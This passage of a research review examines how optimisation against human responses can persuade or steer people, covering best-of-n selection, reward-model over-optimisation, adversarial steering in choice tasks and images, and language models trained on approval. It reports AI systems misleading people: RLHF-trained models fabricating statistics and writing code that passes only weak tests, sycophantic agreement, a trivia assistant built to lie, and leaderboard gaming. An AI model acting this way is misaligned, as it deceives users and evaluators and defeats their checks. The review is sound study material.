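Accuracy here means the correlation between predicted and true effects, which is 0 for a useless predictor and 1 for a perfect one. Spread is the standard deviation of the true effects among the candidates. The last term, e(n), is the average number of standard deviations by which the highest of n random draws from a bell curve exceeds the mean. It is 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20.

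If the candidates' true effects had a spread of three points and the predictor's accuracy were 0.5, choosing the best of 12 would add about 2.4 points, close to the 2.32 points that selection added for open-source models in the British experiment. The comparison is loose, because those models chose a new reply at every turn and the conversations averaged seven turns. If each turn contributed equally, accuracy multiplied by spread would only have to be about 0.2 points per turn to produce the 2.32 points.

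Each additional candidate helps less than the last. With 1,000 candidates e(n) is 3.24, so the gain is only double the gain from 12. With a million it is 4.86, and the gain is triple. Improving the predictor or varying the candidates more would often take fewer resources. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that selection helped commercial models less than open-source ones partly because the commercial models' replies lacked variety. They also note that their reward model chose among replies written under a single set of instructions, so choosing across several strategies could probably have worked better.

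Best-of-n selection also can't move a model very far from its original behaviour. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely a message has become, averaged over the messages the new system sends. For best-of-n it is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.57 for 12 candidates and 2.05 for 20. No single reply can become more than n times as likely, so with 12 candidates a one-in-a-million message would rise to at most 12 in a million at each turn, even if the reward model always scored it highest.

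The formula also rules out exploits by assuming that persuasiveness follows a bell curve, which has very few extreme values. If one reply in a billion were vastly more persuasive than the rest, you couldn't tell from the spread of ordinary replies.

### Over-optimisation

A developer who wants larger gains can select from more candidates or train the persuader directly against the reward model, but both increase the risk of over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this effect. Because human labels would have been too expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models to predict those labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

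The true reward, as the gold model scored it, first rose and then fell, while the predicted reward kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the divergence from the original model, they found that two curves fitted well:

Best-of-n: true reward = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (α − β × log d)

In both, α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first and β how strongly the predictor's errors eventually reduce the gains. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to the starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose the curve's form using data on up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it on up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

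Two kinds of error contribute to this. The first is random noise in the predictor, which causes some inputs to be selected because they scored well by luck. This shrinks the gain but can't turn it into a loss when the noise follows a bell curve. The second is error on answers unlike any in the training data, which Gao and colleagues consider the main cause of the eventual fall. For instance, if longer answers were better in the training data, a reward model might give high scores to answers that are far too long. A predictor of persuasion could make the same mistake with facts. If ten claims persuaded people more than five in its training data, it might wrongly predict that 200 would persuade them even more.

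Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on people's preferences between answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations already distinguished a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test from the performance of a system optimised against it. A reward model that predicts belief change well in old conversations may therefore predict it poorly in the new ones that a search produces.

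The 2022 experiments didn't give a clear rule for how the gain depends on the amount of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. The achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. Their proof assumes that the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Under this assumption, the gain can't exceed σ × √(2K), however good the data. For example, best-of-12 selection with a perfect predictor has a divergence of 1.57, which limits the gain to 1.77σ, and it gains 1.63σ.

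They tested the rule with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a large model as the gold judge. For their smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, while a straight line in M explained only 57%. Log M explained 99.0%, so the result is stronger evidence that the gain grows very slowly than that it follows the exact formula. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

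If the same rule applied to persuasion, going from 56,283 conversations to 30 million would cost more than 500 times as much and add only about a quarter to the achievable gain. The improvement could be 50% or 60% if only a thousandth of the data were relevant to any one topic. Both estimates are long extrapolations. Aouad and colleagues leave testing the rule with human preferences to future work, and belief ratings are much noisier than the labels they used. If messages differ by two points and listeners by 20, as before, the less persuasive of two messages would get the higher rating about 47% of the time. A reward model would need much more data to average out that noise.

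Their proof also formalises the problem with rare exploits. A response that never appears in the data has the same expected reward as an average response, so no amount of optimisation can single it out. This is too pessimistic for real messages, which resemble one another. A reward model can sometimes score an unseen message correctly, but only from its resemblance to messages in the data. If an exploit worked through a weakness that none of those messages had touched, the data would provide no basis for scoring it highly.

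The natural remedy for over-optimisation is to collect new human responses to the optimised messages and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, with fresh feedback before each, should raise the final true reward in proportion to log k, if α and β stay the same from round to round. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites later work showing that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

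Returning to people also makes the search for rare exploits cheaper. A computer could generate a billion candidate messages and use a reward model to shortlist 10,000. Researchers could then send each shortlisted message as often as they like, without waiting for the model to write it again. Detecting a 30-point effect after correcting for 10,000 tests would take about 13 people per message, or 130,000 chats and about $430,000 in wages. The hard part would be getting the exploit onto the shortlist. If the reward model's scores contained no information about that kind of message, a particular exploit among the billion candidates would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of being shortlisted.

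## Experiments that steer human choices and perception

Searching over human responses requires far fewer resources when each person makes a hundred quick choices than when each has one long conversation. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used three laboratory tasks built on quick choices. They trained a program to steer people towards a chosen behaviour, using records of how people normally play but no theory of why.

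### An adversary trained on a model of people

The researchers first fitted a recurrent neural network to people's choices. The network keeps a running summary of past trials. After each trial, it updates the summary with what the person chose and received, then predicts the next choice. Training adjusts the network's weights so that it assigns higher probability to the choices people actually made.

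They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, against the fitted network. The adversary controls what the simulated player sees or receives, and earns a reward when the player does what the researchers want. Finally, they ran the adversary on new people. In two of the tasks, the fitted network also tracked each person's game so the adversary could respond to that person's history.

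The fitted network made the search practical, because training an adversary took hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many to run on people. It served as a very simple simulated listener. Dezfouli and colleagues needed only ten units for the first task, eight for the second and three for the third.

| Task | People used to fit the network | New people tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 484 | 157 | 70% of choices went to the target option, against 50% for no preference |
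| Response inhibition | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors per person, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Trust game | 232 | 209 and 155 | An adversary trained for profit earned more than random play, and one trained for fairness left a smaller gap in earnings |

All of these differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

In the bandit task, a person chooses between two squares 100 times and sees either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad face after each choice. Before every choice, the adversary decides which squares will pay out, but it has to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it can't make one pay out more often overall. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) supplied the task and the data from 484 players. The data would have cost a little over $300 at the rates Dezfouli and colleagues paid their own participants.

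In simulated games, the adversary rewarded the target square heavily at first. Once the player had settled there, the adversary assigned the other square's rewards to trials when the player was unlikely to choose that square, so they went unseen. It also rewarded the target square less often, which barely affected the player's choices and saved rewards for later. If the player strayed, the adversary briefly rewarded the target square more often. Some simulated players tended to try the other square once, get nothing and go straight back. For these players, the adversary put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

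In the response-inhibition task, people press a key when they see one shape and hold back when they see another, which appears on a tenth of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. It placed more of the rare ones late in the session, when people were more likely to press by mistake, but still spread them out, probably because a cluster at the end would have kept people alert. It received no information about each person's performance, so this was the closest of the three tasks to a single input that works on everyone. The 2.2 extra errors were a 23% increase but affected only about 0.6% of trials.

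The trust game has ten rounds. In each, an investor receives 20 units of money and sends any share of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee returns as much as they like. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. The adversary trained for profit repaid generously at first, especially to cautious investors, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The one trained for fairness aimed at equal earnings. If someone sent ten units, it returned about ten of the 30 it received, leaving both players with about 20. The same method can therefore be used to encourage cooperation as well as to exploit people.

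These results do not clearly reveal a flaw in human judgement. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps an estimate of each option's value and adjusts it after every reward. That adversary got the algorithm to choose the target 73.4% of the time, slightly more than people did. It is sensible for a player to prefer the square that has rewarded them more often, but anyone who learns from rewards will be misled if somebody else controls which rewards they see.

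However, the adversary's success depended on the details of how people choose. The version trained on human data steered simulated Q-learners to the target only 55.2% of the time, and the version trained on Q-learning steered the network fitted to people 58.1% of the time. Each had exceeded 73% against the model it was trained on.

In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues (2026) studied adversaries in the bandit and response-inhibition tasks using networks of four units, small enough to analyse completely. They looked for attractors, the states a network settles into if the same thing keeps happening. In the bandit task, the attractor for a player who keeps choosing one option without reward moved from −0.24 to +1.11. If these figures are the log-odds of choosing that option, the probability rose from about 44% to 75%. On this account, the adversary makes people persist through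 a run of losses, so it doesn't have to trick them on each trial.

An attractor describes what would happen if one input were repeated indefinitely, so it can make an effect look larger than it is. In the response-inhibition task, an attractor changed sign, from −2.81 to +1.32, although people in the original experiment made only about two extra errors. A network fitted to games with unusual rewards could also differ from one fitted to ordinary games even if people make decisions the same way in both.

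George and colleagues classified 36% of people as resistant, so the manipulation was far from universal even in these simple tasks. They also report a correlation of −0.60 between a person's attractor before the manipulation and their susceptibility to it. If susceptibility was measured as movement away from that initial attractor, noise alone would produce some of this correlation, because people whose first measurement was unusually low would tend to score higher the second time, whatever the adversary did.

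### Whether data beats psychology

Dezfouli and colleagues showed that an adversary can work without psychological theory, but they did not show that it works better than one based on theory. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches directly. Teams of three students answered 25 rounds of trivia questions with an AI assistant, not knowing that it was programmed to harm the team. In each round, the players gave their own answers, saw the assistant's, and discussed them. Each player then divided a set of influence points among the three players and the assistant. The team scored only the points given to whoever was right, so trusting a wrong answer lowered its score.

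For the first ten rounds, the assistant gave correct answers 75% of the time. In each of the other 15, it chose whether to lie. When it lied, it backed the wrong answer given by the player with the best record so far. Because every exposed lie reduced the team's trust in it, it needed to predict how the team would react.

One version made this prediction with a cognitive model from earlier research, extended to teams. The model represents trust as a probability distribution whose average is

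trust = (1 + a × successes) / (2 + a × successes + b × failures)

where a and b measure how strongly a person reacts to successes and failures. If both are 1, an assistant with eight right answers and two wrong ones has a trust of 75%, and another mistake lowers it to 69%. The other version used a small neural network that predicted how players would divide their points from the round number, who was right in that round, and everyone's record over the last five rounds.

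The data-driven attack significantly lowered scores compared with the first ten rounds (13 teams, p < 0.01). The drop under the cognitive attack was not significant (12 teams, p = 0.12). The data-driven attack was also more effective in a direct comparison (p < 0.05), which is better evidence of a difference between the attacks because two effects of almost the same size can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

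With so few teams, this evidence is only suggestive. By the formula in the previous section, a comparison of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.1 standard deviations, so the experiment could easily have missed real damage from the cognitive attack. Significant differences found in experiments this small also tend to be overestimates. Every team faced an attack in the later rounds, so tiredness could account for some of the drop in scores.

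This wouldn't have been a clean test of psychology against data even with a larger sample. The cognitive version planned over the whole game and received a penalty based on its ratio of right to wrong answers, while the data-driven version planned five rounds ahead and its only objective was to minimise the team's score. The experiment does show that a learned model can beat a poor psychological theory, since the cognitive model predicted how players would divide their points less accurately than simply assuming that they gave everyone the same number.

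A method based on a good theory did much better in the competition that Dan and Loewenstein had announced to compare psychological principles with quantitative models. Researchers entered methods for assigning rewards in the same bandit task, and the organisers tested them on more than 3,500 people. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the entry that produced the strongest bias, which was based on the guess that people find regular patterns attractive even when the patterns are worth nothing. The method rewarded every second choice of the target square, then every third, fourth and fifth, so players kept discovering a new pattern. If a player tried the other square, the pattern stopped until they chose the target again.

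The 262 people who played against this rule chose the target 69.8% of the time, compared with 70% for Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary. The two methods were tested on different groups of people, so a small difference between them could have gone unnoticed. But there is no sign that the trained adversary found a more powerful weakness in this task than three researchers could guess.

*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) reports that quantitative models were the most successful way to shape choices. According to AlphaGalileo's *Beyond intuition*, the winning model, CATIE, combined several known tendencies in how people choose and beat methods based on Q-learning. The competition had separate tracks for rewards fixed in advance and rewards that responded to the player. The pattern rule won the responsive track and also beat every fixed schedule, so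 CATIE probably won the fixed track. CATIE is a quantitative model built from psychological findings, so it blurs the distinction between data and psychology.

### Images that sway human viewers

Experiments on vision use a network even further removed from human behaviour, since it has learned only to label photographs. Researchers alter an image so that the network mislabels it, then test whether the altered image also affects people.

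Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs so that ten networks would mistake, for example, a cat for a dog or a spider for a snake. They added a layer to the networks that blurred the edges of each picture, as the human eye does. Thirty-eight people then saw each image for about 65 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and had to choose between the two labels.

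Any alteration might make a picture harder to recognise, so the researchers also tested images with the same alteration added upside down. People made more mistakes when the alteration was the right way up. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and number of viewers, and puts the increase at four to nine percentage points. The effect varied between people. Elsayed and colleagues report 91 comparisons of a viewer's accuracy on the two kinds of altered image, and in 30 of them the viewer was no less accurate when the alteration was the right way up.

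In another test, viewers had to choose between two labels that were both wrong. For example, they might see an aeroplane altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog, and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the alteration's target label more often than chance would predict, so the alteration was pushing them towards a particular answer as well as degrading the image. However, the images generally didn't fool people who could look for as long as they wanted.

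Veerabadran and colleagues found a much weaker effect that survives unlimited viewing time. They showed people two nearly identical versions of a photograph and asked which looked more like, for instance, a cat, even if the photograph was of something else. In one experiment, with 389 people, the researchers altered one version towards one category and the other towards a different category, then asked about each category in turn. People's choices changed with the question, so they weren't just picking whichever image looked more distorted. When no pixel could change by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, 52% of people's choices were for the version altered towards the category in the question, compared with 85.3% for a network that had played no part in making the images.

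Earlier work had produced conflicting results. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often predict which label a machine would give to a strange image, though this doesn't show that they would make the same mistake themselves. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that the agreement between people and networks was weak and fell almost to chance in better-controlled experiments. It suggests that people had used superficial features, such as colour, to make educated guesses among the few labels on offer. The paired images avoid much of this problem because both versions show the same object.

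Effects larger than the 52% result may be possible. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) used robust networks, which are trained on adversarial images so that small alterations don't easily fool them. Alterations that changed these networks' answers also shifted what people saw, much more strongly than alterations made with ordinary networks.

Stronger effects make it harder to say whether anyone has been fooled. Elsayed and colleagues count an answer as a mistake if it differs from the label people gave the original photo. But if an altered photo of a cat looks like a dog to everyone who studies it, one could reasonably say it has become a picture of a dog. Similarly, if an argument convinces everyone who considers it carefully, researchers would need evidence other than people's reactions to show that it was wrong.

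### Why an attack on a network can work on a person

The calculation behind these images uses gradients, but with respect to the pixels and not the network's weights. Write gᵢ for how much the network's score for "dog" rises when pixel value i increases slightly. If an attacker changes each value by a small amount δᵢ, the score changes by about

Σ gᵢ × δᵢ

When each value can change by at most ε, the best attack moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the score, which adds ε × Σ |gᵢ| to the score. A 256 by 256 pixel colour image contains nearly 200,000 values, so changes too small to notice individually can have a large combined effect.

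A person's tendency to see a dog also depends on the pixels. Call the effect of each one hᵢ. Nobody can calculate these values, but the same alteration changes the person's tendency by about

ε × Σ hᵢ × sign(gᵢ)

where sign(gᵢ) is +1 or −1. If people and the network respond to entirely unrelated features, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel out. If they share even some features, the terms that come from those features add up. The attacker never needs a person's gradient, only a network whose gradient partly resembles it.

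This is why it helps to attack several networks together. Averaging the gradients of ten networks preserves what they have in common and, if their individual quirks are independent, shrinks those quirks by a factor of about three. Elsayed and colleagues illustrated this with one picture of a cat, which looked less like a dog as they used fewer networks to alter it. Removing the layer that imitated the eye also made the picture look less like a dog.

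Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks share a sensitivity to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. Similar wiring can't be the main explanation for their effect, because it also appeared with self-attention networks, which compare distant parts of an image in a way that the visual system doesn't. In direct comparisons, people preferred images made with these networks to images made with convolutional ones, whose design borrows from the visual system. The alterations from the self-attention networks followed object edges more closely, and people also rely heavily on shape.

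Attacks developed against a network transfer better to people when the network represents people well. In the bandit task, the adversary pushed choices 26.4 points above chance against the fitted network and 20 points above chance against real people, about three-quarters as much. With the subtlest images, the effect was 35.3 points on an independent network and two points on people, or about 6% as much. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but it makes sense that attacks would transfer better from a network trained on human choices than from one trained only to label photographs.

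Transfer can also fail when an adversary pushes people into situations that never arose in the original data, a problem similar to over-optimisation of a reward model. Dezfouli and colleagues used small networks partly to reduce this risk, and they suggest the same remedy, which is to collect new human data and refit the network.

The pixel method doesn't work directly on language, because an attacker can't change a word by 1% as they can a pixel's brightness. A sentence also has perhaps 20 words to change, compared with 200,000 adjustable values in an image. A language model represents words as lists of numbers, which a program can adjust gradually, but most of the resulting lists don't correspond to any word. A persuader can still rank complete messages, as in the British experiment, but this is much less efficient than following a gradient.

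### From laboratory tasks to beliefs

These adversaries also had very few moves. The bandit task allowed four combinations of rewards on each trial, the trust game five repayments, and the response-inhibition task two shapes. Records from a few hundred people covered most of what could happen over a short stretch of play. Conversations vary far more, so a model fitted to them will much more often have to predict reactions to inputs that were not in its training data.

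Feedback was also unusually clear. A player in the bandit task learned the result of every choice immediately, and the adversary steered the player by controlling those results. Musaffar and colleagues acknowledge that their model needs accurate information about who was right, which is much easier to get for trivia than for most real decisions. Somebody who hears a claim about immigration policy may never find out whether it was true. A persuader would then have less control over what the person learns from experience, but the person would also have less chance to notice that the persuader is unreliable. In the trivia game, players gave less and less weight to the assistant's answers as its mistakes accumulated, but only after they had lost points.

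People also had little reason to be careful. Against the pattern rule, players who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28 rewards on average, compared with 24.6 for everyone else, so being steered cost about three cents. Players had no prior loyalty to either square and no friends who would object if they switched. Political opinions often have both kinds of support, so they are probably harder to change.

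Attempts to influence choices outside the laboratory have had much weaker results. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that their rule shifted choices by 1.16 standard deviations. They also cite a meta-analysis of nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, such as making organ donation the default. After correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average effect was only 0.04 standard deviations. But most nudges are not found by automated search, and few can respond to each person's last choice, so a trained system might do better.

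Image manipulation might affect beliefs more directly. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that someone could alter a politician's photograph before an election to make them look unusually trustworthy or untrustworthy. They did not test this, and neither did Veerabadran and colleagues, who later treated it as an open question whether alterations can target impressions like trustworthiness at all. To test the idea, researchers would need a network trained on people's judgements of faces, and would then need to check whether making a candidate look slightly more trustworthy changed what people believed about them.

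## Language models trained on people's approval

Dezfouli, Musaffar and their colleagues set out to steer people. Companies that train chatbots on people's approval mostly want good answers, but, as Cotra argued, this training can also reward a model for appealing to people's biases.

### Wrong answers that people accept

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage, then argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

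Both tasks used small models, with about seven billion weights. For the reading task, the researchers trained two versions, each against a different reward model. One reward model was trained on 38,716 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The other was trained on human judgements of arguments about similar passages. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests. They meant this to imitate the students who would evaluate the programs, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

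The researchers then showed people answers from before and after training, without revealing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on tests of their own. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted as right |
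|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. True accuracy hardly improved in any of the three settings, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a change of −1.8 points for the model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. With the other reading model, evaluators did worse than chance.

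Carelessness doesn't explain the higher error rates. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. The increase also didn't come only from a few gullible people, since error rates rose for 71% and 76% of readers under the two reward models and for 90% of the students. But each person judged a limited number of answers, so some error rates would have risen by chance, and these figures don't show that nearly everyone shares a weakness.

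Before training, the reading model already invented evidence, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model sometimes defended one answer and then the other. After training, it argued consistently for one conclusion, made up statistics that supported it, quoted the passage selectively and made subtler mistakes about cause and effect. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading, and made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators usually looked for. One of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

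Much of the gain therefore came from removing the signs of a bad answer. It is understandable that people believe a consistent argument backed by figures, especially with only three minutes to check it. Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved, and people accepted far fewer wrong answers from these models than from those trained on imperfect rewards.

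### A flaw in the reading task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems when they examined the code and reran part of the training. The software cut off each passage after 482 tokens (pieces of words), although the passages averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could not check an argument against the text. In the rerun, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

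Chandna and colleagues then switched to a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but removed the passage again, accuracy stayed near chance. This is good evidence that the model had failed to learn to answer correctly because the passage was missing.

Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators can't check everything either. That is a reasonable defence of limiting what the reward model saw, since people who rate long answers rarely read every source. But it is a poor reason to hide most of the passage from the model that had to answer the question, which a developer would normally avoid doing. The original paper didn't mention either restriction.

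The critique is also limited, because it reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. The programming task had a milder version of the problem, with about a third of the prompts cut short. A tight limit on program length may also have encouraged dense code.

The flaw is partly an advantage for testing whether a search can find persuasive inputs. Because the model could not determine the correct answers, the reading task tested almost only whether training on approval finds convincing arguments. It did find them, and they worked on people who had taken no part in the training. But the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary training, where a model can often gain approval by being right.

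### Agreement with the user

Accuracy conflicts with approval most obviously when the user is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found that all five were sycophantic, meaning they told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of the truth. Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged its answer. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

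The researchers tested whether human preferences encouraged this, using 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers had chosen the more helpful reply. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model then predicted people's choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. However, no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also preferred truthful replies.

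Another test used 266 misconceptions. Crowd workers chose between a reply that explained the mistake and one that convincingly endorsed it. They usually preferred the explanation, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The workers were judging someone else's conversation, so the test may understate how much people like having their own mistakes endorsed. The reward model for Claude 2, which was trained partly on human judgements, scored the endorsement above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the endorsement above a full explanation 45% of the time.

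Optimising against that reward model had mixed effects. Choosing the reply it scored highest, out of up to 32, reduced some forms of sycophancy, but other forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so imitation of human writing probably contributes too.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) later asked whether people prefer agreement even when it is inappropriate. They used a language model to grade replies in the datasets HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, the last of which draws on annotators in five countries. The table gives the probability that people preferred the more agreeable reply minus the probability that they preferred the less agreeable one.

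| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement is modest overall and often appropriate, and it depends on who is judging. Chatbot Arena voters, who rate replies to their own questions, strongly favoured replies that supported invalid moral claims. The crowd workers behind HH-RLHF, who only imagined themselves as the user, favoured such replies much less. The datasets differ in other ways, but we would expect this gap if people particularly like hearing that their own behaviour was justified.

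Even a modest preference can have a large effect after training. When the two replies in a pair differed in agreeableness, HH-RLHF workers and Chatbot Arena voters both chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. A reward model usually turns such preferences into log-odds, which here gives agreeable replies an advantage of ln(59/41) = 0.364. Developers also usually penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour. If the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the ideal trained model is

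new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

With β = 0.1, the odds of an agreeable reply rise by a factor of e^3.64, or about 38. A model that agreed 10% of the time before training would agree 81% of the time afterwards. This calculation assumes that the replies are otherwise equally good and that training reaches its theoretical optimum, so it shows what is possible rather than what usually happens. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives general conditions under which a bias in the data changes a model's behaviour in this way.

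Sycophancy remained common in later models. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), research from 2025 found models that complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time, and models that endorsed either side of a moral conflict depending on whose perspective they were given. Besides human votes, the content of a prompt can also cause sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models, without further training.

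### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that used a stronger form of approval training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update unintentionally made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

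The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also acknowledged that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

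OpenAI's standard pre-release tests had looked good, but none of them specifically measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users. The trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward, including thumbs ratings. A model that had learned to please people would therefore do well in it.

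The episode shows that a company can make a model noticeably more flattering without intending to. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for the separate changes, so the episode doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed. Experiments with simulated users, like those by Williams and colleagues, can isolate the effect of such ratings. Chandna and colleagues criticise the reading experiment but accept that optimising for users' ratings has led real products to mislead people. They think the evidence is much weaker when models are trained on paid annotators' judgements instead.

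The flattery was also easy to notice. After two days of monitoring that included users' feedback, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. People can enjoy individual replies and still object to the overall pattern, which is one reason to collect feedback later. *RLHS* (2025) tested this with 200 people in marketplace scenarios. People's satisfaction with a model trained on immediate feedback dropped significantly once they had hindsight. A model trained with simulated hindsight served people better, although its immediate ratings were slightly lower.

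### What wins a blind vote

Chatbot Arena voters don't know which models they are comparing, so brand names can't influence them, but the way an answer looks can. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that ran the site, estimated this influence by adding style to the usual ranking formula:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + Σ γ × style difference

Each γ measures how strongly one feature of style affects votes. The γ for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If LMSYS scaled each feature to a standard deviation of one, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would win about 56% of the time.

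Correcting for style changed some models' rankings substantially. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top model stayed first. The correction may be partly unfair because longer answers may also be more useful, and LMSYS acknowledged that an observational analysis cannot separate the effect of length from that of usefulness.

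Tone also matters. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which the site published in April 2025 under its new name, LMArena, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After the analysis accounted for length and formatting, however, the coefficient for a very positive tone was only about an eighth of the coefficient for length. Emojis had almost no effect.

There was also an example that month of a company optimising for these votes. Meta had entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, which LMArena described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The model dropped in the ranking after LMArena corrected for style and tone. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some developers tested models privately on the site and published scores selectively. Testing and selecting models this way amounts to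 best-of-n selection among whole models, with votes as the reward.

The effects of style vary across settings. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only a modest preference for longer replies and almost no effect of polite wording. In *SocialArena* (2026), models played roles in short exchanges and raters had to justify each choice. The winning reply was longer in only 51% of comparisons. This fits the older finding that people rely less on cues when they have a reason to think carefully, though short replies also leave less room for length to matter. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of about 137,000 French votes, found that many of the associations between votes and formatting, length or language overlapped, so these features can't each be treated as a separate weakness.

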